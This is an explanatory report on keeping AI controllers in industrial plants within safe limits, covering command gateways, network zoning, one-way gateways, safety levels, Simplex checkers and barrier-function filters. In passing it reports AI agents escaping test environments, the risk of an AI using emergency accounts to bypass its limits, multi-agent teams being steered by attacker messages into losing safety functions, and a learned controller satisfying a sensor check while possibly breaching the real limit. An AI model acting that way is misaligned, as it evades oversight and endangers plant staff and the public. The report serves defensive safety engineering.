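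One response is to make the rules depend on the state of the plant. For example, the gateway could refuse to close valve B unless valve A is open. But if a valve takes a minute to close and the agent sends both close commands within a second, the gateway will allow both because each valve is still open when it checks. So it must account for commands in progress or wait for each one to finish before accepting the next.

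With 20 valves, engineers could review all 190 pairs by hand, but not the more than one million combinations of open and closed valves. It is more practical to set a rule for the physical quantity that matters, such as a minimum flow through the pump, and use a simulation to check whether each command would break it.

The gateway should check each physical limit separately. *SiLR* (2026) tested several gates on 42,410 unsafe actions in a simulated grid where both voltage and line loading were under strain. A gate that combined both into one score admitted about 41% of the actions, while one that compared each quantity separately admitted none. With a single score, a large improvement in line loading can hide a smaller but dangerous change in voltage. *SiLR* assembled these actions for the test, so the percentages don't predict how often such errors would occur in practice.

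Another approach is to limit sequences of commands. A pump motor heats up each time it starts, so a gateway might allow only three starts an hour. This requires a record of earlier commands, which a simple list of permissions lacks. *Tether* (2026) provides a policy engine for such rules. In one example, it blocks an agent from uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive list, unless the agent has since rewritten the file. In one demonstration, *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) locked an agent out for 300 seconds after its third refused request. It also blocked a legitimate $50 transfer in that demonstration, because the rules checked the type of action but not the amount or recipient.

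Neither reply works well when effects are slow. If a change in chemical dose takes two hours to reach the sensor, an agent could make several more changes before the state check showed a problem. Rafy leaves harmful sequences of commands to future work, and Xia's tests judged one request at a time. There is also little reason to assume teams of agents will catch such problems themselves. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a nuclear control room run by five language-model agents, where only high-impact actions need approval. As Xia notes, attackers who sent the team a series of messages could make it lose critical safety functions.

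The most dependable protection is probably to keep each agent's total authority small. If an agent controls three settings, engineers can simulate the plant at every combination of their lowest and highest permitted values, which takes 2³ = 8 runs. With 20 settings, it would take over a million. Testing the extremes is enough only if the danger rises or falls steadily with each setting, so engineers should also test some values in between. If any combination is unsafe, they can narrow the limits before connecting the agent.

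## How are AI components isolated from control and safety systems?

Isolation prevents an AI tool from bypassing its command gateway. To isolate the tool, engineers divide up the plant's network and the computers that run the tool, and give safety functions their own equipment.

### Zones and conduits

The practice of dividing a plant into zones and conduits comes from IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control. Firewalls block anything not on a conduit's list of permitted traffic. A waterworks that uses an AI model for maintenance might have five zones: control, safety, a buffer network, the AI server and the business network. The table lists the conduits it might open between them.

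| Conduit | Permitted traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Control to buffer | Pump readings, once a minute |
| Buffer to AI server | Copies of those readings |
| AI server to business network | Maintenance recommendations |
| Safety to control | The safety system's status, for display only |

This design opens four of the 20 possible one-way routes between its five zones. An intruder who took over the AI server could send false recommendations to the business network but would have no permitted route to the PLCs. The buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, lets the plant and outside systems exchange data without connecting directly. CISA wants new AI connections to go through the plant's existing buffer network and access servers.

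Blocking traffic by default also helps with AI that the operator did not ask for. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant following IEC 62443 should face little risk from such features, because the conduits block their traffic unless someone allows it. Conduits only control network traffic, so a feature that runs entirely inside a controller can still change what the controller does. CISA therefore advises operators to get details of AI features from vendors, and the ability to switch those features off.

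The strength of a zone depends on the equipment that separates it from its neighbours. Many plants divide one physical switch into several virtual networks (VLANs), so an AI server and a PLC may share a switch and be separated only by its settings. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with international partners, rates such settings as "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim measure. It recommends physical separation, where OT shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes VLANs as a useful starting point but warns that people can misconfigure them. The Australian approach seems better for an AI server with any outside connection, since a single wrong setting on a shared switch could put the server on the same network as the PLCs.

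Physical separation is harder for a utility with pumping stations spread over hundreds of kilometres. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests dedicated fibres or wavelengths where the utility owns the cable. If the utility has to use a telecoms carrier, the Directorate suggests treating the carrier as potentially hostile and encrypting the traffic with a dedicated device. Encryption doesn't prevent outages. According to iTnews, a nationwide outage at the carrier Telstra on 8 July 2026 interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains. A learned controller that manages a remote station from a central server therefore needs a fallback controller at the station.

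### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway (data diode) physically restricts data to one direction, unlike a firewall, which is software that can be misconfigured or hacked. In a common design, a light source on the plant side sends data down an optical fibre to a detector on the other side. The far side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, even if an attacker controls every computer there.

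Most network programs need replies, which a diode blocks. They exchange opening messages, called a handshake, and then wait for confirmation that each piece of data has arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can drop these handshakes and harm operations. Designers usually solve this with a helper program on each side. The plant-side program answers the plant's computers and sends their data across the diode, and the other program passes it on.

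The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it may send each one twice. If the link loses one message in 10,000 at random, it will lose both copies of only one message in 100 million. A loose cable would lose every copy, so messages should also carry sequence numbers that let the receiver detect a gap and raise an alarm.

One-way gateways are the strongest form of isolation, but they work well mainly for the least dangerous tools, such as an advisory model outside the plant that predicts pump failures. They don't suit an active tool that needs to send settings back, because any return route removes the physical guarantee that data flows only one way. An operator can put the active tool inside the control zone, but it is then next to the equipment, and its command gateway becomes the main protection.

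### Where the model runs

The operator also has to decide which machine will host the model.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's cloud | Large models and quick updates | Stops when the plant disconnects |
| Business network | The operator controls the machine | Shares a network with email and web browsing |
| Separate AI zone on site | Needs no internet connection | Staff have to bring in updates |
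| Control zone | Fast enough to control equipment | A fault or intruder is close to the PLCs |

CISA points out that cloud hosting can delay data and that AI may not meet OT's strict timing requirements, which matter most when the AI takes part in control. A two-second delay is tolerable for a dosing controller that makes a decision every ten minutes, but not for a model that has to react to a pressure surge within 50 milliseconds.

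Hosting a server on site does not by itself isolate it. A server in the plant's basement with an open internet connection is less isolated than one across town that receives data only through a one-way gateway. Location mainly determines who controls the server and whether it keeps working when outside links fail.

### Sharing a computer

The operator of a small plant may want to run an AI model on the same industrial computer as the plant's control software. Engineers can divide the computer into partitions, a method long used in aircraft. Each program gets a fixed share of processor time and a fixed region of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to read or write outside that region.

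Suppose the computer works in cycles of 100 milliseconds, with 40 for control, 20 for communications, 30 for the AI model and 10 spare. If the model needs 45 milliseconds, the scheduler stops it after 30 and lets it finish in the next cycle. The control program still starts on time, although the model's answer is late. On an ordinary office operating system, the model's extra 15 milliseconds might delay the control program.

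Programs in separate partitions can still affect each other. For example, they often share the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. If the model fills the cache during its turn, the control program has to reload its own data and runs more slowly. Engineers should time the control program with the model under its heaviest load. If the control program takes 28 milliseconds alone and up to 37 with the model running, a 40-millisecond slot is long enough but leaves only 3 milliseconds to spare.

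Timing is harder to guarantee on a shared accelerator, such as a graphics processor, because these chips are designed to maximize total output rather than to meet deadlines. They often finish one job before starting the next. A fault detection job that needs 8 milliseconds will take 68 if it is submitted just after a language model has started a 60-millisecond job. If the two jobs run side by side, they compete for memory, and the detector's time depends on the language model's workload. Some accelerators can be split in hardware, with separate memory for each part, although the parts may still share the connection to the main computer.

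Average speeds can hide this problem. A detector that runs ten times a second and meets its deadline 99.99% of the time still misses about 86 deadlines a day. Those misses hardly matter for a maintenance tool, but an active tool should have its own accelerator and a timer that discards late answers and switches to the fallback controller.

A separate computer is easier to assess than a partitioned one. The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared virtual-machine hosts and shared storage among the dependencies that operators should eliminate between vital and other systems. Partitioning is therefore reasonable for an AI tool that belongs in the control zone anyway, but it is a poor way to run an office AI assistant on a plant computer.

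Software barriers may also have to withstand the AI itself. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review, these include designing controls with the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

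### Independent safety systems

An AI tool with no network path to the safety instrumented system might still be able to disable it through something they share. The safety system therefore needs its own power, sensors, logic and shut-off equipment.

A shared power supply is an easy-to-overlook link between AI components and safety systems. If an AI server and a safety controller are on the same circuit, a short in the server can cut power to both. Engineers often design emergency valves to close when they lose power, so the short may only cause an unnecessary shutdown. A safety system that needs power to act would fail. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants non-critical networks to be unable to control backup power supplies and generators. An energy-saving AI tool on the business network should therefore be unable to switch off a generator that supplies vital equipment.

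Engineering tools are another shared dependency. If staff use one laptop to program both the PLCs and the safety controller, malware on that laptop can reach both. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) cites Triton, malware that in 2017 targeted the systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems through microsegmentation, which creates small zones around individual pieces of equipment.

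### The six usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI into levels by how much it can affect a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table paraphrases the levels and adds examples from an imaginary waterworks.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
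| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the emergency valve |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in a safety sensor |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system and can decide how a function works | A model writes the valve's shut-off logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system but cannot decide how a function works | A model suggests tests for engineers to run |
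| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller's mistakes make the emergency valve close more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function, with enough separation and control of its behaviour to have no effect on it | A model uses copied readings to plan pump maintenance |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. According to Flehmig and colleagues, engineers can use existing safety methods to develop and review class I technology, but these methods only partly work for class II and don't work for class III. At level D, however, existing ways of reducing risk are enough because an assessor can examine the separation instead of the model.

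Level D allows a model that keeps learning during operation. This learning introduces untested changes, which would be a serious problem at level A1. At level D, they cannot weaken the safety function, although they can still make the tool's advice worse.

The line between levels C and D is hard to draw. Suppose an emergency valve fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the plant needs it once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If a new learned controller lets the water reach the limit every month, the valve will fail about once in 83 years, even though the AI never sends it a command. Level D is therefore difficult to justify for most active controllers, because engineers would need to show that the AI cannot change how often the safety system has to act.

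### A hydrogen refuelling design

Flehmig and colleagues aimed for level D in their October 2026 design of the hydrogen forecasting tool described earlier. The independent emergency shutdown acts when hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% of the air, and the tool is meant to warn operators before then. The tool uses the first ten seconds of a leak to estimate the flow, which it needs for its forecasts.

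The separate monitor checks the tool's inputs and internal workings, and reports to the operators. If the forecast approaches the flammability limit, the tool recommends reducing the refuelling rate, increasing ventilation or turning on sprinklers. The tool can't start any of these measures itself, so the operators decide whether to use them. Fast action might stop the leak from triggering an expensive emergency shutdown.

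The tool should stay outside the safety function because its forecasts are not accurate enough. In tests, its forecasts of the hydrogen concentration were wrong by an average of 1.8 percentage points when it was given the true leak rate and 2.5 points when it had to estimate the rate. The limit is about 4%, so a forecast of 2% gives little assurance that the true concentration is below it. The data came from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of a channel 5.8 metres long. The design is still a proposal, and engineers would have to retrain the tool for a real ship's compartment.

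The separation is also incomplete, because the AI uses copies of readings from the shutdown system's own sensors. Copying prevents the AI from altering the original readings, but a sensor that reads too low would give both systems the same wrong value. Suppose the shutdown fails in 1% of leaks, half the time because of its sensors, and the AI and operators together miss 10% of leaks for other reasons. Both layers would then fail in about one leak in 180, compared with one in 1,000 if they were independent.

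This does not rule out level D, because Flehmig and colleagues require the shutdown system to reach its safety integrity level without help from the AI. But it does mean a ship's owner should not count the forecasts as a second, independent layer of protection. There is also a case for level C, because the plant would need the emergency shutdown more often if reassuring forecasts led operators to wait when they would otherwise have acted.

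### What crosses the boundary anyway

An isolated AI tool still needs updates, which staff may bring in on a USB drive. They can scan the drive on a separate machine, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that these scanning machines may not receive their own updates while a plant is disconnected. Scanning for malicious software can also miss a model trained on poisoned data, because the model may contain no such software. Staff should therefore verify the vendor's signature, as CISA recommends for data on removable media, and repeat the plant's own approval tests.

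According to CISA, attackers have also entered networks through the unrestricted remote access that operators gave to vendors and through compromised updates from trusted suppliers. They have stolen passwords from office systems that shared logins with OT, and CISA advises operators to keep the two login systems completely separate. An operator can also keep the AI vendor's connection closed when nobody is using it, which is 99.7% of the time if the vendor needs two hours a month.

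People also carry information across network boundaries. An operator who reads a recommended setting on one screen and types it into another bypasses every firewall and one-way gateway in between. Even a perfect network boundary would not prevent the unsafe switching action in the CSIRO scenario.

Zones with no network link can still affect each other through the physical process they share. If two pumping systems draw from one tank, an AI tool that controls the first can empty the tank and leave the second running dry. The second system needs its own level sensor and low-level cut-off.

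### Zero trust

Because network boundaries sometimes fail, security agencies now recommend zero trust, which assumes an intruder is already inside the network and checks every user, device and connection there too. CISA and four other US government departments and agencies published a guide to applying zero trust to operational technology (OT) in April 2026. CISA warns operators not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap (the absence of any network connection) for its security, since people can bridge air gaps.

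The guide covers OT in general, but some of its advice applies directly to AI tools. It recommends setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. A maintenance model could then read the speed and vibration of pump 3 but not change them or read anything else. CISA also recommends that each zone rely as little as possible on anything outside it to keep running.

Zero trust is harder to apply in a plant than in an office. Some older PLCs cannot check who sent a command, and some old equipment goes offline when an ordinary security scan reaches it. Strict checks could also lock out an operator during an emergency. CISA therefore treats emergency access as essential and suggests temporary, closely audited accounts for it. Only people should be able to use these accounts, because an AI tool could use one to bypass its own limits. NSA has since issued its own zero-trust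 advice for OT in defence and national security. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA advice describes the growing use of AI in OT as a source of new risks.

### Three months without outside connections

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate set a much longer isolation target for operators, who should be able to run critical services for three months with their vital systems disconnected from the internet and all other networks. Its July 2026 guide explains how to prepare.

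Complete disconnection is a last resort, and the guide recommends a gradual plan. The table uses the guide's example of a fictional electricity transmission company and adds the AI tools that each stage would probably affect.

| Stage | Connection that the company cuts | AI tools likely to be affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Tools that need remote support |
| 2 | On-site staff's remote access to OT | Assistants on office computers that query the plant |
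| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Models in the cloud or on the business network |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' OT | Forecasts that use neighbouring grids' data |
| 5 | All remaining links | Any tool outside the vital systems |

The operator has to decide which AI tools are vital. Heidi Hutchison, an assistant director-general at the agency, told iTnews that businesses may regard a system as vital even if water or power would keep flowing without it. Most AI tools probably fall into this group. Hutchison said the target is three months because a company might cope without its billing system for a week or two, but losing it for three months would force the company to plan properly.

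Long disconnections reveal dependencies that a short test would miss. If an AI server uses a 90-day security certificate that it renews online, the certificate will expire before the three months are over. A clock that drifts by one second a day will be about 90 seconds out by the end, which could make agreement checks between sites fail. The Australian guide lists certificate and time services among the dependencies that can stop systems from working in isolation. It recommends testing all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss dependencies.

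Staff also need to be able to do the AI's work. If a cloud-based controller adjusts the chlorine dose every hour, replacing it for three months would require about 2,200 manual adjustments or a simpler fallback controller. CISA warns that people who depend on AI may lose their manual skills, so operators should practise working without it.

The Australian Signals Directorate is not a regulator and cannot enforce this target. The July guide says complete isolation may be impractical for operators with widely scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. It advises them to strengthen the boundary around OT and prepare to rebuild vital systems quickly.

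### Evidence that segmentation limits harm

CISA describes network segmentation (dividing a network into zones) as one of the most effective security controls in OT. This is a judgement by experienced agencies, and CISA gives no measurements to support it.

The incidents that the Australian Signals Directorate and iTnews cite offer only indirect support. In 2021, an attack on the office systems of the US company Colonial Pipeline led it to shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution. Fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted a week. Keeping intruders away from control equipment is therefore not enough if a company can't operate without its office systems. During Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016, engineers isolated substations by hand. This shows that emergency disconnection is possible, but not how much damage it prevented. Well-known cases are also a biased sample, because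 attacks stopped at a firewall rarely make the news.

Survey evidence is weaker still, and much of it comes from companies that sell security products. Food Engineering cites IBM's 2025 study, in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. This is evidence that the controls help only if a smaller share of the other organisations lacked them. The study also covers access controls in businesses generally and did not test whether dividing a plant's network reduced harm.

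Insurance losses could be a better measure, because insurers record what each incident cost. However, a plant with a well-segmented network probably also has better backups and more security staff, so segmentation might account for only part of any difference in losses. Researchers would need to compare plants with similar backups and staffing.

Even good data on attacks would be weak evidence of how well isolation contains AI faults. An attacker usually has to find a way from one zone to another, which segmentation makes harder, but a faulty model can do harm through the conduit that the operator opened for it. If a dosing controller sends a command for the wrong dose in the right format to the right PLC, a firewall would typically let it through. None of the incidents above involved an AI fault, so they cannot show how often isolation would contain one. Operators could start collecting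 this evidence by recording every harmful output, where it went and what stopped it.

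## Can a simple checker keep an AI controller within safe limits?

A command gateway can refuse a dangerous command, but the equipment then stays at its last setting, which may be dangerous an hour later. Runtime assurance adds a second, trusted controller. Simple software monitors the AI controller's commands, or the state of the plant, and switches to the trusted controller when necessary for safety.

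Engineers then have to prove the safety of the checker and the trusted controller instead of the AI. The code for both can be short enough for a person to read line by line.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is Simplex, which was developed in the 1990s to let plants try new control software without risking a costly failure. Sha (2001) later set out the reasoning behind it. Many engineers believed that writing several different versions of a program made a system more robust, and Sha asked whether this was true when development effort is limited. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the paper, Sha found that such diversity can raise or lower reliability, and that it matters more to have a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions.

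Suppose, for example, that a fast new sorting program sometimes makes mistakes. A few lines of code can check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the original list instead. The final result is always correct, however bad the new program is.

A plant is harder to protect because nobody can undo a flood, so the checker has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent the accident. Simplex has four parts, shown here for a water tank.

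| Part | Job | In the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted controller | Runs the plant in normal operation | A learned controller adjusts the inlet valve to save energy |
| Monitor | Compares the state of the plant with a boundary | A short program reads the water level |
| Switch | Decides which controller commands the equipment | The same program disconnects the learned controller at a set level |
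| Fallback controller | Brings the plant to a safe state and keeps it there | A fixed rule closes the valve |

In the traditional design, described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the fallback controller and the switching logic in advance. They do not need to certify the untrusted controller, so they can update it without repeating the proof. This avoids a problem with testing, where every update to a model restarts the count of failure-free hours.

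The checker needs protection from the controller it checks. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the switching logic and the fallback on a separate chip. It cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed a PLC, to show that an attacker can take over even a controller that engineers trust. The fallback is still part of ordinary control, so a plant also needs its independent safety system.

Simplex remains the usual starting point for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified. In the paper's scheme, engineers use testing to help set the monitor's thresholds and formal verification to establish the limits that the monitor enforces.

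### When the switch has to act

The boundary must be low enough that the valve can close before the water reaches the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 10 m, the tank has an area of 20 m², and the inlet valve takes 120 seconds to close. With the valve fully open and the outlet shut, the net inflow is 0.5 m³/s, so the level rises by 0.025 m every second. A switch set at 9.9 m would leave only four seconds to stop the water.

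If the valve closes at a steady rate, the flow falls in a straight line from 0.5 m³/s to zero and averages 0.25 m³/s. Closing therefore adds 0.25 × 120 = 30 m³ of water. This raises the level by 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 m, so the switch must act by the time the level reaches 8.5 m.

The monitor and the valve motor also take time to respond. If ten seconds pass before the valve starts to move, another 0.5 × 10 = 5 m³ enters and the level rises another 0.25 m. The switch must then act by the time the level reaches 8.25 m.

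This calculation uses the size of the tank, the largest possible inflow and the speed of the valve, all of which engineers can measure. It uses no information about the AI, because it assumes that the learned controller holds the valve wide open until the last moment. The result therefore applies equally to a good controller, a badly trained one and one that an attacker has taken over.

Many plants have no fallback as simple as closing one valve, and a complicated fallback may be nearly as hard to verify as the AI. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof that the fallback is safe with a check during operation. Before each command from the untrusted controller takes effect, software checks whether the fallback would still have a safe plan afterwards. If so, the software allows the command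 and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan it stored.

Mehmood and colleagues proved that this arrangement is safe even when neither controller has been verified. In one of their case studies, it prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof holds only if the outcome of each plan is predicted correctly.

### Safety filters

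A Simplex switch gives the AI full control until the plant reaches the safety boundary, then removes the AI from control. A safety filter instead leaves safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones only as much as needed to keep the plant safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) stresses that such a filter works independently of the controller whose commands it checks.

The most common kind uses a barrier function, written *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the plant. The function gives a safety margin. States with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

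*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(now), with 0 < *γ* ≤ 1.

The constant *γ* (gamma) is the largest share of the remaining margin that the plant may use in one step. With a margin of 2 m and *γ* = 0.1, at least 1.8 m must remain after the first step and 1.62 m after the second. With *γ* = 1, the plant may use the whole margin at once. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), *γ* = 1 makes the check permissive, while values near zero make the filter intervene early and gently.

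For the tank, 10 m minus the level would be a bad choice of *h*. At 9.9 m with the valve wide open, the margin would still be positive even though no command could keep the water below 10 m. The margin has to allow for the water that enters while the valve closes. If the inflow is *q*, the valve needs 240*q* seconds to close and the flow averages *q*/2, so 120*q*² cubic metres enter and the level rises by 6*q*² metres. A suitable function is therefore

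*h* = 10 − level − 6*q*².

At 8.5 m with an inflow of 0.5 m³/s, this gives 10 − 8.5 − 1.5 = 0, the same boundary as without the delay. If the valve closes at full speed, *h* stays constant, because the allowance for further rise shrinks by exactly as much as the level rises. Closing the valve is therefore always a permitted command.

Suppose the level is 8 m, the inflow is 0.25 m³/s and the filter checks commands every ten seconds with *γ* = 0.1. The margin is 10 − 8 − 0.375 = 1.625 m, so at least 1.46 m must remain after ten seconds. The AI requests an inflow of 0.29 m³/s, which would raise the level by 0.135 m and leave a margin of 1.36 m. The filter therefore sends the largest inflow that meets the condition, about 0.261 m³/s. With *γ* = 1, the original request would have passed.

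The proof of safety is short. If *h* starts at zero or above, the condition keeps it at zero or above after one step, since 1 − *γ* is never negative. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the plant never leaves the safe set. Mathematicians call this property forward invariance. It depends on several assumptions:

- The filter knows the true state of the plant.
- Its model predicts the next state correctly.
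- The equipment carries out the command.
- Every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition.
- The safe set excludes every dangerous state.

Engineers can relax the second assumption by allowing for model error. If the tank model might be wrong by up to 0.05 m in each step, the filter can require the predicted margin to be at least 0.05 m above the condition's minimum. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of tightening. The guarantee holds only while the real error stays within the stated bound. The paper also discusses aircraft and robots whose controls change acceleration before position, much as a valve command changes the flow before the level.

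The filter needs little computing once engineers have a valid barrier function, but finding one is hard. The tank has two important quantities, while a distillation column may have dozens that affect one another. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls this difficulty a well-known drawback and notes that researchers now use neural networks to approximate the function for complicated systems. These approximations have worked well in experiments, but they lack the formal guarantee that is much of the reason for having a simple checker.

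### Trials in data centres and buildings

The best-documented field trials used simpler limits than these. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. The system cut cooling energy by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators said applying the recommendations took too much work, so the companies let the AI change the settings itself.

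*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of different settings. It discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain and those that broke the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a separate set of limits. If the AI broke a limit, control moved smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

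The companies also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting that this would use some extra energy. Google reported that efficiency at launch was 12% better than the same sites' past performance, and about 30% better nine months later. Changes in weather or equipment since then may explain part of the gain.

The later building trials were better designed. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, a learned controller and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

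The learned controller chose 12 settings every five minutes. It first generated about 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 fixed limits on the settings, such as a chiller water temperature between 40 and 52 °F. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and 24 plant readings for the next 15 minutes. The software discarded any combination whose predicted readings broke a limit. From the rest, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result.

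Software can always enforce a limit on a setting, but a limit on a future reading is only as reliable as the prediction. Luo and colleagues added one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to the predicted reading as a safety margin. If the networks predicted 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, the combination would pass a 45 °F limit because the sum is 44.9 °F. Even if that standard deviation described the real error perfectly, a combination exactly at the cut-off would have about a 16% chance of breaking the limit.

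The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, and it kept the readings within their limits about as often as the existing controller did. These figures also come from the companies involved (Google, DeepMind and the equipment supplier Trane), but the alternating days make them more convincing than a comparison with past energy use. They may understate the savings at a typical building, because the team had tuned the existing controller before the trial.

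The building returned to its old controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted settings. A person then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Like Simplex, this setup hands control to a backup controller, but it lacks Simplex's guarantee because the handover can come after a limit has been broken. That delay is acceptable when an office gets too warm, but it would let the tank overflow.

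*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, well short of a lasting rollout. It does not treat Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues describe the two systems' core algorithms as similar. A checker that does not rely on the controller's internal workings operates the same way with either method.

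### From one distillation column to a standard product

Yokogawa's trial used learned control on a column in a chemical plant, where a mistake can be far more serious. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Automatic control could not handle two of the column's valves, mainly because rain, snow and other weather changes disturbed the process, so operators had been adjusting them by hand.

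Yokogawa (2022) describes a project that took 18 months, most of it before the AI controlled anything. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design data, then checked its behaviour against past records, including those of earlier problems. Next they gave it live readings and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. During this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators entered the AI's valve settings by hand.

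The controller then ran the two valves continuously for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, and engineers had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. The products met the plant's standards with essentially no human intervention. The current version keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level, and staff hope to reach 2%. Yokogawa also reports that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control, and that the same model remained usable after maintenance work changed the plant.

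All these results come from Yokogawa and its customer, and neither describes a comparison on alternating days. They are useful for judging energy and quality, but 840 hours is far too short to show that dangerous failures are rare, so the plant still relies on its interlocks to protect against them.

Learned control has since spread to larger plants. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents are learned controllers, not language models. After the agents had trained on a simulator, engineers introduced them in three phases. In initial results, published while the companies were still evaluating the system, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less electricity. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached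 a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's existing safety functions and interlocks remained fully intact.

Most recently, on 19 November 2026, Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that the learned controller runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops. If that is right, buyers should ask whether one hardware fault could stop both the AI and its fallback.

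These deployments show that learned controllers can do useful work inside fixed limits, but they are weak evidence that the limits would stop a dangerous command. None of the published accounts describes engineers sending dangerous commands to test the checks, or reports how often the checks intervened. Engineers could test the checks cheaply by replacing the AI with a program that sends the worst possible commands to a simulated plant, and seeing whether the switch acts in time.

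### How the guarantee fails

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The table shows what would happen in the tank if one of them failed. The switch is set at 8.25 m, and the outlet is shut in every case except the third.

| Failure | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False reading | The level sensor reads 1 m low | The water rises to 11 m |
| Wrong plant model | The inflow is 0.7 m³/s instead of 0.5 | The water rises to 10.7 m |
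| Missing hazard | Engineers set no minimum level | The AI empties the tank and the outlet pump runs dry |
| Unavailable fallback | The valve jams half shut | The water passes 10 m about 30 seconds after the jam |

A stated sensor error is easy to allow for. If the reading may be up to 0.1 m low, the switch can act at 8.15 m. A sensor that has come loose, as at Taum Sauk, can be wrong by much more, so the monitor needs a second, independent measurement of the water level.

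In one of the building trials, the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, and one chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, and it was one if the main sensor was right. But if the main sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was actually at 47 °F, and the AI had learned to break the limit while every check showed that it complied.

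Plant models go out of date because equipment wears. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lost capacity over months or years as dirt built up, then improved immediately after cleaning. The tank's valve could also slow down over time. If it took 180 seconds to close instead of 120, the water would peak at 10.75 m. Operators should therefore time the valve regularly and recalculate the boundary if closing takes longer.

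Missing hazards may be the hardest problem, since no formula can reveal a danger nobody has thought of. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. The engineers needed long discussions to produce the 59 limits on settings and the 24 on readings. Some of the limits conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the old controller broke them too.

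Some hazards also come from a sequence of states that are each safe on their own, like the repeated pump starts that a command gateway has to count. The building team allowed each chiller to start or stop no more than once every two hours, and left the number of running chillers to a fixed rule. A barrier function for temperature alone would miss overly frequent starts, so engineers would have to add the time since the last start to the plant's state.

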